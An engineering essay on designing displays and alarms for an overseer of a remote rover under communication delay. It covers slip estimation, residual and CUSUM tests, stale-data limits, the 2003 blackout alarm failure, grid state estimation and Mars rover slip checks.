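A smoothed position is also hard to label accurately, because it mixes two predictions, one of which is already known to be out of date. SISO's *Guide for DIS Plain and Simple* (2013), a draft glossary from a simulation standards body, uses one term, "remote entity approximation", for both extrapolation and smoothing, but an overseer's display should distinguish between the two.

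Smoothing may be right for someone who steers by a predicted camera view, since a view that lurches every few seconds would be hard to drive by. An overseer's map should instead jump to the corrected position. It could leave a faint outline at the old position for a few seconds, with a note such as "moved back 0.2 m, third time running". This is a design judgement, since none of these sources tested whether people notice or understand jumps.

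Heller's program also counts time from a report's arrival, because the network delay is negligible in his setting. On the rover's 60-second link, counting from arrival would put the drawn rover about 5 metres behind the real one on soft ground.

### Correcting the speed as well

Restarting the prediction from each report, or re-anchoring, stops the error from growing but does not remove it. Suppose the overseer sends no stop order and the rover drives on through soft ground.

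| Time | Error with re-anchoring, just after a report | Error without re-anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 100 s | 1.2 m | 2.0 m |
| 200 s | 1.2 m | 4.0 m |
| 600 s | 1.2 m | 12.0 m |

An overseer who mistakes the size of each jump for the remaining error will think the display is six times as accurate as it is. Each jump is only 0.2 metres because it corrects ten seconds of slipping, but the drawn position depends on at least a minute of driving at the wrong speed.

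The residuals show how to correct the speed. As long as the model uses the commanded speed, each residual is about −0.2 metres, and the rover should have driven 1.0 metre between recordings:

estimated slip = −(sum of residuals) ÷ commanded distance over the same period

One residual gives 0.2 ÷ 1.0, or 20 percent. If each position has a typical error of 5 centimetres, this estimate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points. Using six residuals in a row reduces the uncertainty to about 1.2 points. The improvement is this large because neighbouring residuals share a position. If a shared position is 5 centimetres too far forward, one residual is 5 centimetres too high and the next is 5 centimetres too low, so the error cancels in the sum.

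If the model included a slip of 20 percent, the display at 70 seconds would correctly draw the rover at 0.8 + 0.08 × 60 = 5.6 metres. Estimating the speed from a full minute of positions, instead of only two positions, reduces the typical prediction error from 46 to 11 centimetres, but the display then needs a minute of new positions to adjust fully.

A learned speed is also out of date by the length of the delay. Suppose the rover returns to firm ground at 100 seconds and speeds up to 0.10 metres per second. The first position to show this is measured at 110 seconds and arrives at 170. Just before it arrives, the display draws the rover 1.4 metres behind its actual position. If there is a cliff ahead, drawing the rover too far back is more dangerous than drawing it too far forward. The display should therefore keep a range that includes driving without slip, even when recent reports agree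 on 20 percent slip.

Once the model has learned the slip, the residuals fall to about zero even though the wheels are still slipping. The display should therefore show the estimated slip itself. Whether a residual is large enough to count as abnormal depends on how much residuals vary in normal driving.

### Decisions made on the old picture

Correcting the drawing does not change the orders that the overseer gave while the drawing was wrong. Suppose that at 60 seconds she ordered the turn into the gap between the rocks, 12 metres from the start of the soft ground. The order will arrive at 120 seconds, when the rover is only at 9.6 metres.

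The first observation to show a problem arrives at 70 seconds. If the software corrects only the position, it predicts a turn at 11.8 metres, which may seem close enough. If it also corrects the speed, it predicts that the turn will come 2.4 metres too early. A program that checks past approvals must therefore use both the revised position and the revised speed.

To make such a check possible, the software has to save certain facts with each approval:

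- the predicted state that the overseer saw, and the moment it referred to
- the observation behind the prediction, with its time of recording
- the assumptions of the model, such as a slip of zero
- the time at which the order should take effect

The last item determines which orders to check. An order she sent 40 seconds before the rover reached the soft ground takes effect 20 seconds after the rover gets there, so the slip affects it too. A search of only the orders she sent after time 0 would miss that order.

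When a delayed player fires a shot in Bernier's game, the server moves the other players back to where they appeared on the shooter's screen and uses those positions to decide whether the shot hit. The target may have run behind a wall by then, so players complain of being shot around corners. An auditor can similarly reconstruct what an overseer saw to judge fairly whether an approval was reasonable at the time. In the game, the reconstructed positions determine the outcome, but the rover will turn at 9.6 metres whatever the overseer saw.

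She can cancel the order only if the cancellation arrives before the order takes effect. If she sends a cancellation at 70 seconds, it arrives at 130, ten seconds after the turn. She can never cancel an order that takes effect on arrival by using the same link, because the cancellation travels no faster than the order. If she had told the rover to turn at 150 seconds, she could have cancelled the turn by sending a cancellation by 90. When it is too late to cancel, the software should show this and where the rover will be when the next order can reach it.

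The correction must also reach everyone who used the old position. Someone may have written it down, read it out over the phone or copied it into another program, and correcting the screen does not correct those copies. In the MH370 case, the airline's correction reached a radar controller while the supervisor who had relied on the false position was resting. The software should record which people and programs received a predicted state, send each one the correction and ask the people to confirm that they have read it.

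### Whether beliefs follow the screen

An overseer may see the correction and still reason from the old position. Psychologists have found this in other settings and call it the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read messages about a warehouse fire. One message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the correction offered another cause, such as arson. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that explicit warnings about the effect reduced but did not eliminate it.

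The effect may be weaker for an overseer than for these readers, who were only following a story. She has training, a reason to pay attention and new positions every ten seconds. A corrected display also replaces the old position with a new one, much as the arson gave readers a new cause to replace the paint.

But it does not replace what she concluded from the old position. If she decided at 66 seconds that the rover had passed a rock at 6 metres, moving the drawing back a little will not necessarily make her reconsider. The experiments suggest that a correction should give the cause and spell out the consequences, though nobody in them was watching a predictive display. At 90 seconds, after three residuals of −0.2 metres, the message about the turn could read:

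"The rover is moving slower than predicted because its wheels are slipping about 20%. It is now near 7.2 m, not 8.4 m. The turn you ordered at 60 s will start near 9.6 m, before the gap. It is too late to cancel the turn, because a stop sent now would arrive at 150 s."

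## Detecting that the display has departed from reality

Each position from the soft ground falls 0.2 metres short of the prediction. A normal drive also produces residuals, because every recorded position contains an error and no ground is perfectly even. The software therefore has to detect when a residual is too large to be ordinary variation, or when too many residuals in a row are in the same direction, and standard statistical tests exist for both.

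### Testing one residual

The residual test has four steps, shown here for the report that arrives at 70 seconds:

1. Take the residual, the observed position minus the stored prediction for the same moment. Here it is −0.2 metres.
2. Work out the expected spread, the typical size of a residual when nothing is wrong. Its square is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the measurement. The old and new positions each have a typical error of 5 centimetres. If uneven ground normally adds another 7 centimetres in ten seconds, the expected spread is 0.1 metres.
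3. Divide the residual by the expected spread and square the result. This gives the normalised squared residual, here (−0.2 ÷ 0.1)² = 4.
4. Compare it with a threshold from the chi-square distribution, which describes how the squares of bell-shaped errors vary. If the model and the spread are right, the value exceeds 3.84 in 5 percent of reports and 6.63 in 1 percent.

The rover's value of 4 is just above the 5 percent threshold and well below the 1 percent threshold. A 5 percent test would therefore sound an alarm at 70 seconds, when the first affected position arrives, but a 1 percent test would not.

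The drawback of the 5 percent test is that it raises more false alarms. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) explains that the false-alarm rate is one divided by the average number of reports between false alarms. A 5 percent rate therefore means an average of one false alarm every 20 reports, so on firm ground the overseer would hear one about every 200 seconds. At 1 percent, she would hear one about every 17 minutes.

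Real residuals also scatter around −0.2 metres. With ordinary noise, the 5 percent test would flag about half of the reports from the soft ground, and the 1 percent test about 28 percent. If the rover spent 2 percent of its time on such ground, about five in six of the 5 percent test's alarms would be false, and an overseer would soon stop taking them seriously.

The same test can cover several quantities at once, but this can hide an error in one of them. If the software also tests the rover's sideways position, the 5 percent threshold rises to 5.99. A rover that is exactly on its line but 0.2 metres short still scores 4, so the alarm no longer sounds.

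The residual test needs only observations. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts it with a test of the estimated state, which requires the true state and so works only in simulation or with an external measuring system. A builder should run that second test during trials, for example by tracking the rover with a surveying instrument, because the residual test cannot detect an error common to all the positions the rover reports.

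### When the expected spread is wrong

The test is reliable only if the expected spread is accurate. If a builder assumes 0.2 metres instead of 0.1, the soft ground will produce a value of 1 and will not trigger the alarm.

An auditor can check the assumption by averaging the normalised squared residuals in the logs. For a single quantity, the average should be close to 1. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), a higher average means the estimator understates its uncertainty or is biased, and a lower one means it overstates its uncertainty. The auditor should calculate a separate average for each type of ground. Otherwise, a spread that is too wide for firm ground and too narrow for sand could give an overall average of 1.

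The thresholds are also based on normally distributed errors. Suppose one report in ten comes from rocky ground, where residuals are typically three times as large as elsewhere, and the overall spread is still 0.1 metres. The 1 percent test then gives a false alarm in about 2.5 percent of reports, or every six and a half minutes instead of every 17. *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise* (2019) shows how to calculate the false alarm rate when the noise is not normally distributed.

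Many tracking programs use the same test to discard any observation above the threshold, on the assumption that the sensor was wrong. Engineers call this gating, and it can badly mislead an overseer. A program with a 5 percent gate would discard the first position from the soft ground and continue from the old one. Ten seconds later, the next position would be 0.4 metres short of the prediction, so the program would discard that too. The display would keep showing the rover at full speed because the program was discarding all the evidence that it had slowed.

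Gating also makes the remaining residuals look too small. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) gives a formula for this effect, which occurs even when the model is perfect. With a 5 percent gate on one quantity, the average normalised square of the accepted residuals is 0.76 instead of 1. A builder who estimated the spread from those residuals would get 8.7 centimetres instead of 10, and her 5 percent test would then reject almost 9 percent of good reports. The paper's remedy is to divide the average by the expected 0.76.

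An overseer's display should keep rejected positions visible, label them "does not fit the prediction", and count them. One rejected position may well be a sensor error, but four in a row more likely mean that the model is wrong.

### Adding up small errors

A test of single residuals ignores the clearest sign of the soft ground, which is that every position falls short. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds the shortfalls up:

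new sum = old sum + (shortfall ÷ expected spread) − allowance

The software resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum. An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit. A second sum, with the sign reversed, detects a rover that is ahead of its prediction.

With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, each report from the soft ground adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

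| Position recorded at | Report arrives at | Shortfall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 70 s | 0.2 m | 1.5 |
| 20 s | 80 s | 0.2 m | 3.0 |
| 30 s | 90 s | 0.2 m | 4.5 |
| 40 s | 100 s | 0.2 m | 6.0, alarm |

These are expected values, which ignore noise and any correlation between residuals. When the noise is independent from one report to the next, the average number of reports before an alarm is almost the same. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on such tests, gives 4.01 reports for an error of this size. The same settings produce a false alarm once every 465 reports on average, or about every 78 minutes.

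Waiting lets the rover travel farther before it stops. If the overseer orders a stop at 100 seconds, the order arrives at 160 seconds, when the rover is at 12.8 metres. An order at 70 seconds would have stopped it at 10.4 metres, but she would have been acting on a kind of alarm that goes off every few minutes when nothing is wrong.

The next table uses run lengths from the same chapter. Its single-residual test alarms when a residual exceeds three times the expected spread. Both columns count reports starting with the first affected one.

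| Slip | Shortfall per report | Single-residual test | CUSUM | Display error just after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 370 (false alarm) | 465 (false alarm) | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 m | 155 | 38 | 0.3 m |
| 10% | 0.1 m | 44 | 10 | 0.6 m |
| 20% | 0.2 m | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 m |
| 30% | 0.3 m | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 m |
| 50% | 0.5 m | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 m |

CUSUM is far better at detecting small persistent errors but slightly slower to detect large ones, so the chapter recommends running both tests. The smallest errors still take minutes to detect, but they do the least harm because re-anchoring stops them from growing.

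The allowance is usually half the error that the builder wants to detect quickly, measured in expected spreads. An allowance of 0.5 therefore suits a shortfall of 0.1 metres per report, or 10 percent slip. Which error the builder needs to detect depends on the definition of divergence. At 10 percent slip, the predicted position is 1.2 metres wrong when a new order arrives. If the gap between the rocks leaves more room than that, the builder can choose a larger allowance and get fewer false alarms.

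The sum also gives an estimate of the error:

shortfall per report = expected spread × (allowance + sum ÷ number of reports since the sum was last zero)

At 100 seconds this is 0.1 × (0.5 + 6.0 ÷ 4) = 0.2 metres. The alarm can therefore include a probable cause, "about 20% slip since roughly 0 s", which is much more useful to the overseer than a red light.

After an alarm, the software normally sets the sum back to zero. Lucas and Crosier proposed starting from half the limit instead, in case the correction did not work. If the sum started at 2.5, two more reports from the soft ground would raise it to 5.5, which is above the limit. This change cuts the average time to detect such an error from 4.0 reports to 2.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

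The run lengths in the table assume independent residuals, but the rover's are not quite independent. Errors in neighbouring residuals partly cancel, which makes false alarms rarer than the table suggests. A long gentle slope would make them more frequent, because it slows the rover a little in every report. Porter, Joshi and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes*, note that engineers typically assume independence when they calculate false-alarm rates, and that simulations have shown a consistent error as a result.

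It is safer to measure the false-alarm rate on recordings of normal drives. At one false alarm every 78 minutes, collecting 20 takes about 26 hours of driving. The ISO standard *Control charts* (2021) describes general procedures for setting up CUSUM schemes.

The rover could run the same tests itself and raise the alarm a minute earlier. The sum stops rising once the model has learned the slip, so the display software should keep the alarm on the screen until the overseer acknowledges it, and should also keep a second sum based on the commanded speed.

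### Surprise in learned models

A learned world model also has a prediction error, which researchers often treat as a measure of physical surprise. Under that interpretation, a high error would mean that something physically unlikely has happened. An overseer could use the error to detect trouble in a video, where nobody has written down a motion model.

In these models, one network turns video frames into lists of numbers called latent representations. Another predicts the numbers for later frames, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual numbers. Unlike the rover's residual, this error has no natural unit, so a builder must set the threshold by experiment.

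Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether this works. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In half the clips the ball stopped at the height of the platform, which is impossible over the opening, and in the other half it fell past that height, which is impossible through the platform. A version of V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta, received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest.

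The model's average error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. So the impossible event had the higher error over the opening, as it should, but the normal event had the higher error on the platform. A threshold that Hristov and colleagues fitted on separate scenes gave 53.9 percent balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent. It flagged about 69 percent of the normal clips as impossible, including every normal landing on the platform.

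Colour also affected the error. In three models that predict the result of an action, a change of hue raised the error even though the movement was the same. For one of them, DINO-WM, a large hue change raised the error 16 times as much as a wrong action did when the two were matched for their effect on the pixels. The wrong-action clips still had the higher total error, because movement is harder to predict in the first place. In a different set of clips, changing the hue throughout lowered the error for another version of V-JEPA2. An overseer who set a threshold at noon might get false alarms, or no alarm when one was needed, when the light turned red in the evening.

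More encouragingly, when Hristov and colleagues kept the outcome the same but gave the models the wrong action, the error rose in all three. The error therefore contains information about whether the machine did what someone ordered, which is much of what an overseer wants to know. But other things also raise the error, and it is difficult to distinguish them from a failure to carry out the order.

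The ball experiment covers one type of simulated scene with few camera positions and colours, and Hristov and colleagues do not claim that prediction error is useless for detecting anomalies. But their results show that a builder cannot assume a threshold chosen in one setting will work in another. The builder would need to test the threshold on normal and abnormal events in the light, weather and surroundings where the machine will operate.

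The uncertainty maps developed by Mei and colleagues do not need a later observation, so they can warn the overseer as soon as the model generates a frame. In tests with unfamiliar lighting, the generated video got worse over time and the stated uncertainty rose with it. But a map of this kind can miss errors, because it shows only where the model predicts them.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction is a way of putting limits around any predictor, including a learned one, without assuming that its errors are bell-shaped or that its model is right. The builder collects past cases in which she knows both the prediction and the outcome, and sorts the errors by size. For a 95 percent bound from *n* cases, she takes the error at this position in the list, counting from the smallest:

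position = 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up

Suppose she has 99 earlier drives and takes one 60-second prediction from each. The formula gives position 95, so if the 95th smallest error is 0.5 metres, the next prediction has at least a 95 percent chance of being within 0.5 metres of the truth. With fewer than 19 drives, the position is past the end of the list, so she can't get a 95 percent bound.

The guarantee depends on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new drive in with the old ones would make no statistical difference. If the old drives were all on firm ground and this one is on sand, the guarantee no longer applies, and the rover will be 1.2 metres from its predicted position. Taking all 99 predictions from one drive is also a mistake, because neighbouring predictions tend to be wrong together.

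Even when the assumption holds, the 95 percent is an average over all conditions. If one drive in twenty crosses soft ground, the bound could be wrong on every one of those drives and still be right 95 percent of the time overall. An overseer who reads "95% certain" beside a rover in sand would then be badly misled. Builders can reduce the problem by calculating a separate bound for each type of ground, provided they have enough drives on each and know which type the rover is on.

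The same method can set an alarm threshold that at most 5 percent of normal cases exceed. In the ball experiment, this threshold would have prevented most of the false alarms, but it would probably also have missed most of the impossible events, because balls that fell through the platform had a lower error on average than balls that landed on it.

### Silence and maximum age

All these tests need reports. When the reports stop, there is no residual, so software that only checks residuals will never raise an alarm about a rover that has lost power.

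A missing report is evidence of a breakdown, and the evidence is stronger the less often a healthy system is silent. Suppose that the odds of a breakdown just before any given report are 1 to 10,000, and that a healthy rover loses 2 percent of its reports. A broken rover sends none, so the first missing report multiplies the odds of a breakdown by 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50, which raises them to 1 to 200. A second missing report multiplies the odds by 50 again if losses are independent, but losses may come in bursts, for example because the rover has driven behind a hill. If a healthy rover loses half of the reports that follow a lost one, the second missing report only doubles the odds.

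| Missing reports in a row | Odds of a breakdown, independent losses | Odds of a breakdown, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 200 | 1 to 200 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 100 |
| 3 | 12.5 to 1 | 1 to 50 |

Three missing heartbeats are almost proof that something is wrong if losses are independent, but they mean little if losses come in bursts, just as radio silence meant little to the controllers waiting for AF447. A builder who wants missing heartbeats to be informative must therefore make their delivery reliable, for instance by sending them over two links that do not fail together.

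The delay limits how soon the alarm can sound. If the rover loses power just after recording its position at time 0, that position reaches the overseer at 60 seconds and looks normal. The first missing position is due at 70 seconds, and the third at 90.

A prediction also needs a maximum age, such as 100 seconds for the rover's predicted figure. After that, the software removes the figure and leaves the last observed position and the range on the screen. Every other item needs its own limit, depending on how quickly it can change.

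The timer that measures the age of the data must run on the overseer's own computer, because a timer that advances only when a message arrives will stop when the messages do. If the whole screen freezes, a label such as "60 s ago" will stop changing, so the display should also include something that visibly moves, such as a clock with seconds.

### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. In one control room involved, the absence of alarms seemed to mean that nothing was wrong. This account comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

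FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had software that sounded an alarm whenever a line or a piece of equipment went outside its limits. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the system generally kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations, but nothing in it was set up to report that the alarms had stopped.

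At 14:41 the main server failed, and its work moved automatically to a backup. The stalled alarm program moved with it, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts of measurements on the control room wall kept scrolling, but their pens stayed at the last valid value. The investigators found no indication that any operator noticed the flat lines.

The computer staff received automatic pages about the servers but did not tell the operators. When they restarted the main server at 15:08, its diagnostics showed that every expected process was running. The alarm program counted as running because the computer had started it, but it was still frozen. Nobody checked with the control room whether alarms were coming through.

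Meanwhile, at 14:32, a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant because FirstEnergy had no alarm or record of the event, but the alarm program had stopped working. An operator first mentioned the alarm problem to the computer staff at 15:42. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American grid's reliability body, says that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software. By then three major lines had failed after touching overgrown trees.

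To detect this kind of failure, the software can send a labelled test fault through the whole system every few minutes and confirm that an alarm appears on the overseer's screen. A heartbeat from the server would not have been enough here, since the restarted server was healthy.

False alarms can also show whether a test is working. The rover's 5 percent test should give an average of one false alarm in every 20 reports. A working test with the right expected spread would give none in 120 reports (20 minutes) only about 1 time in 500, so if that happens, probably either the test has stopped or the expected spread is too large. Likewise, the recorded positions of a parked rover should still vary by a few centimetres, and a perfectly constant position suggests a stuck sensor or an old value that a program keeps repeating.

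### State estimation in power grids

Power grids are too large to measure completely, so operators have long had to estimate their state. They use a state estimator, a program that combines the available measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltages and power flows that fit best. A second program, contingency analysis, uses that estimate to calculate what would happen if a particular line or power station failed.

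The estimator can find faulty measurements because the grid has more meters than it needs. Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two take it out. The meters read 100 megawatts in, and 60 and 52 out. More power cannot leave than enters, so at least one reading is wrong. If each meter has a typical error of 2 megawatts, the expected spread of the imbalance is about 3.5 megawatts. Dividing the actual imbalance of 12 megawatts by that spread and squaring the result gives about 12, well above the threshold that normal meter error would exceed only 1 percent of the time.

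The test shows that something is wrong, but not which meter is at fault. A fourth meter, at the far end of the second outgoing line, can identify the faulty one. If it reads 40 megawatts, the reading of 52 is almost certainly wrong. A common procedure is to remove the measurement with the largest normalised residual and solve again.

The fault may instead lie in the model, as it did in 2003 at MISO, which coordinated grid reliability for FirstEnergy and others in the region. MISO normally ran its estimator every five minutes.

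| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator's solution has an unacceptably large mismatch, because the model includes a line that is out of service |
| 13:00 | An analyst has corrected the line's status and gets a good solution |
| After 13:07 | He goes to lunch, having forgotten to turn the five-minute schedule back on |
| 14:02 | A different line, Stuart–Atlanta, fails, and nothing updates the model |
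| 14:40 | Staff discover that the estimator is not running and restart it, but it cannot find a solution |
| 15:09 | An engineer suspects Stuart–Atlanta, and an operator wrongly tells him that the line is in service |
| 15:29 | The operator rings the neighbouring coordinator and learns that the line has failed |
| 15:41 | The contingency analysis works again |
| 16:04 | Both programs are back under automatic operation, about two minutes before the cascade of failures begins |

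At 12:15, the mismatch test correctly showed that the measurements and the model disagreed. But in the afternoon, people trusted the model. The engineer spent about 20 minutes looking for a solution with the failed line modeled as in service, even though the measured flows contradicted this. When a rover's residuals become abnormal, the overseer can make the same mistake by looking for a faulty sensor when the actual cause is soft ground. An alarm should therefore include an assumption that a person can check, such as "this model assumes that Stuart–Atlanta is in service".

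A maximum age for estimates would have helped with the other failure. By 14:40 the last good solution was 100 minutes old, though a new one was due every five minutes. A label that showed the estimate's age and turned into a warning after ten minutes would have shown the problem while the analyst was still at lunch.

It is unclear whether a working estimator would have prevented the blackout. The Task Force concludes that without one, MISO could not give prompt early warnings. But MISO's operators also missed switch openings that their own alarms had registered in FirstEnergy's area, and FirstEnergy did not routinely run a contingency analysis. The estimator was one of several chances to notice the danger in time, and MISO still considered it under development.

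### Errors that agree with the model

Every test so far looks for disagreement between the observations and the model. An error that fits the model produces none.

Suppose the rover had measured its position by counting wheel turns. In soft ground the wheels turn at the commanded rate while the rover falls behind. The rover would report 1.0 metre at 10 seconds, 2.0 at 20 and 3.0 at 30, as predicted, so every residual and the cumulative sum would stay at zero. Each report would reset the display to a false position, and the error would grow by two centimetres a second without limit. After ten minutes the display would show the rover at 60 metres when it was at 48.

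A more sensitive threshold would not help, because there is no discrepancy to detect. The same is true if somebody deliberately falsifies the reports to fit the model. Porter and colleagues point out that false data can leave residuals with the same statistical pattern as normal ones, so a chi-square test cannot tell them apart. A long run of small residuals is therefore good evidence that the model and the sensor agree, but weaker evidence that either is right.

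The first defence is an independent sensor, which fails in a different way from the original. A camera that measures the distance to known rocks would put the rover at 0.8 metres when the wheels give 1.0, and the software can test the difference like any other residual. Two wheel counters would give the same wrong distance. Two satellite receivers are only partly independent because they rely on the same satellites.

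AEP's call to FirstEnergy was also an independent observation, because AEP had its own equipment at its end of the line. The call did no good because the operator was free to ignore it. A rule requiring a check of the actual equipment whenever two sources disagree would have made the call more useful.

Authenticated timestamps protect against old or substituted reports. The sensor attaches the time of recording and a running number to each reading, then uses a secret key to calculate a code from all three. The receiving software recalculates the code and rejects a report if the codes differ, if the number has already appeared or if the time is too old for the known delay. These checks also catch accidental faults, such as a relay that sends a stored message twice. They prove which sensor made a report and when, provided the key is secret and the clock is right. They do not prove that the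 reading is correct, so an authenticated wheel count can still be wrong.

The third defence is dynamic watermarking. The control software adds small random variations to its commands, keeps a private record of them, and checks whether the observations show the expected effects. An old recording, or a feed from another machine, would lack those effects, so the residuals (the differences between observed and predicted states) would correlate with the secret variations.

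For the rover, the software could set the commanded speed at random to either 0.09 or 0.11 metres per second every ten seconds. Each variation shifts the next position forward or back by 0.1 metres, which equals the expected spread and is therefore hard to see in a single report. Over 16 reports, however, the average response would be four times its typical error. Larger variations would give a quicker answer but disturb the drive more.

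Porter and colleagues tested the watermark on a path-following Segway robot and compared it with a chi-square test, CUSUM and a moving-average test. The watermark detected false data that the other three missed, and the robot followed its path no worse. The method's proof covers only errors that persist indefinitely, so a practical version, which checks a limited number of recent reports, can miss a brief error.

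A test signal shows that the reports come from a machine responding to the current commands. It would not have revealed that the wheel counter was misleading, because the wheels do speed up and slow down as ordered. To detect the soft ground, the overseer still needs a measurement that does not depend on the wheels.

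## Limiting what may be ordered on a prediction

The cumulative sum test on the overseer's computer raises an alarm about the soft ground at 100 seconds. Her stop order takes another 60 seconds to arrive, and by then the rover has travelled 12.8 metres from where it began to slip. If the rover ran the same test aboard, the alarm would come at 40 seconds and the rover could stop at once, after 3.2 metres.

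A more sensitive test on the overseer's computer would help only a little, because the delay remains:

distance before a remote stop = speed × (time the test needs + round trip)

Even if the test took no time, the rover would travel 0.08 × 120 = 9.6 metres, so no display would let the overseer save it from a pit 5 metres into the soft ground. The rover therefore needs the authority to stop without her permission. She can still decide where it should go, how much slip is acceptable and whether it may start again, since those decisions can wait for a round trip.

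The rover must also be able to refuse some orders, because she bases them on predictions that may turn out to be wrong.

### Orders that depend on a state

At 60 seconds, the overseer ordered a turn into the gap at 12 metres. If the rover simply obeys, it will start the turn 2.4 metres too early. She can prevent this by attaching a precondition, a state that must hold for the order to take effect. If the gap leaves half a metre to spare on either side, the order could be "Turn if you are between 11.5 and 12.5 metres. Otherwise stop and report."

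The instruction to stop is necessary because she doesn't learn of the refusal until 180 seconds. If the rover refused the turn but kept driving, it would be at 14.4 metres by then, past the gap.

Tying the order to a place is often better still. If she tells the rover to turn when it reaches 12 metres, it will turn at 150 seconds, in the right place and without further messages. This works with any amount of slip, as long as the order arrives before the rover reaches the gap.

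Both kinds of order need an independent measurement of position. A rover that counted wheel turns would measure 12.0 metres at 120 seconds, accept the order and turn too early.

Software has an equivalent for changes to a shared record. Suppose a warehouse record shows five pumps in stock. A clerk opens it, and while she is reading, a colleague sells three pumps and changes the number to two. The clerk then sells one and saves "four", which is what her old screen implies, although only one pump is left. The internet standard RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (2022), defines conditional requests, which prevent this:

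1. The server sends the record together with a version label, the entity tag.
2. The clerk's program sends her change back with the same label, in a field named If-Match.
3. The server makes the change only if the label still matches the current version. Otherwise it refuses with the code 412, "Precondition Failed".
4. The program fetches the new version, and the clerk decides whether her change still makes sense.

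A rover's position changes constantly as it moves, so its precondition needs a range rather than an exact match. The check also covers only what the builder included in it, so a matching label on the stock record does not prove that the customer's address is still right. A server can check and save in a single step, but a rover takes time to turn, so it has to keep checking while it carries out the order.

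### Expiry, lost contact and irreversible acts

A precondition can cover only what the machine can sense. The overseer may have approved a route for reasons the rover cannot check, for instance because another vehicle was due to keep clear of it until noon. Such an order needs an expiry time, after which the rover ignores it. If an order must take effect at a particular moment, it can be late by no more than the spare distance divided by the speed. With half a metre to spare at 0.10 metres per second, that is five seconds. The rover's clock must be accurate to well within that time.

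Stop orders for a rover should usually not expire. A late stop wastes time, while a late order to drive may lose the rover.

A machine that depends on its overseer while it moves should stop safely when it loses contact. The remotely driven car built by Prakash and colleagues made an emergency stop after 200 milliseconds without a command. A Mars rover is out of contact for much of its drive, so its orders have to limit distance and time instead.

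The strictest safeguard is to delay irreversible acts until an observation arrives. If the rover is carrying an instrument that it can put down but not pick up again, the overseer should first order it to stop, and order the release only after receiving a position recorded after the stop. The rover stands still for at least 120 seconds between stopping and releasing the instrument.

Delay makes more acts irreversible. An act is irreversible here if it would do its harm before news of it could reach the overseer and her correction could get back. A turn towards a cliff three metres away may be easy to reverse for someone standing beside the rover, but not for someone whose signals take a minute to reach it.

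### How Mars rovers check their own slip

Human planners send NASA's Curiosity rover the commands for a complete drive and see the result later. If the rover's software detects or predicts an unsafe state, it stops the rover and blocks further driving, as Rankin, Maimone and colleagues describe in *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years*.

The rover measures slip with visual odometry, which compares pictures of the ground from before and after a step of about one metre. By tracking stones and other features between the pictures, the software calculates how far the rover really moved. It then works out:

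slip = distance between the wheel-based and camera-based positions ÷ distance according to the wheels

*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the same formula for Curiosity's successor, Perseverance.

Curiosity's planners set two slip limits for each drive, using pictures of the route and the rover's recent performance nearby. The rover stops immediately if one measurement exceeds the "fast" limit, or after a set number of measurements in a row exceed the "slow" limit. The software normally ignores stretches shorter than 0.35 metres, where a small error could look like serious slip.

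Planners set other limits, including no-go zones, time limits and maximum motor currents, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). One of Curiosity's drives shows why several limits are useful. The rover's right wheels were in sand and its left wheels were on firmer ground, so it slipped by up to 78 percent and began to turn. The limit on heading changes ended the drive.

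Each visual odometry measurement takes 47 seconds on average. At Curiosity's top speed of 4.2 centimetres per second, a metre of driving takes 24 seconds, so measuring at every metre makes a drive take about three times as long. In a faster mode, the rover checks its slip only every 20 metres. The engineers chose that distance based on how deeply they were willing to let the wheels sink. An earlier rover, Opportunity, had dug itself in after some 45 metres of commanded motion and was stuck for five weeks.

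A good way for a builder to choose the interval between checks on any machine is to work out how much harm the machine could do between two checks, then pick an interval after which people could still recover it. Curiosity's team moved towards more frequent checks after the rover partly sank and then made poor progress in rippled sand. Maimone, Patel and colleagues report in *Visual Odometry Thinking While Driving* that the rover used visual odometry for more than 87 percent of its driving in its first nine years.

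The cameras can fail where the rover needs them most, because bare sand has few features to track. They failed in only 94 of 20,682 attempts, but the planners still limit how many failures they allow. Before one drive over featureless ground, they expected trouble and allowed ten failures. The eleventh stopped the rover 2.82 metres short of the planned distance.

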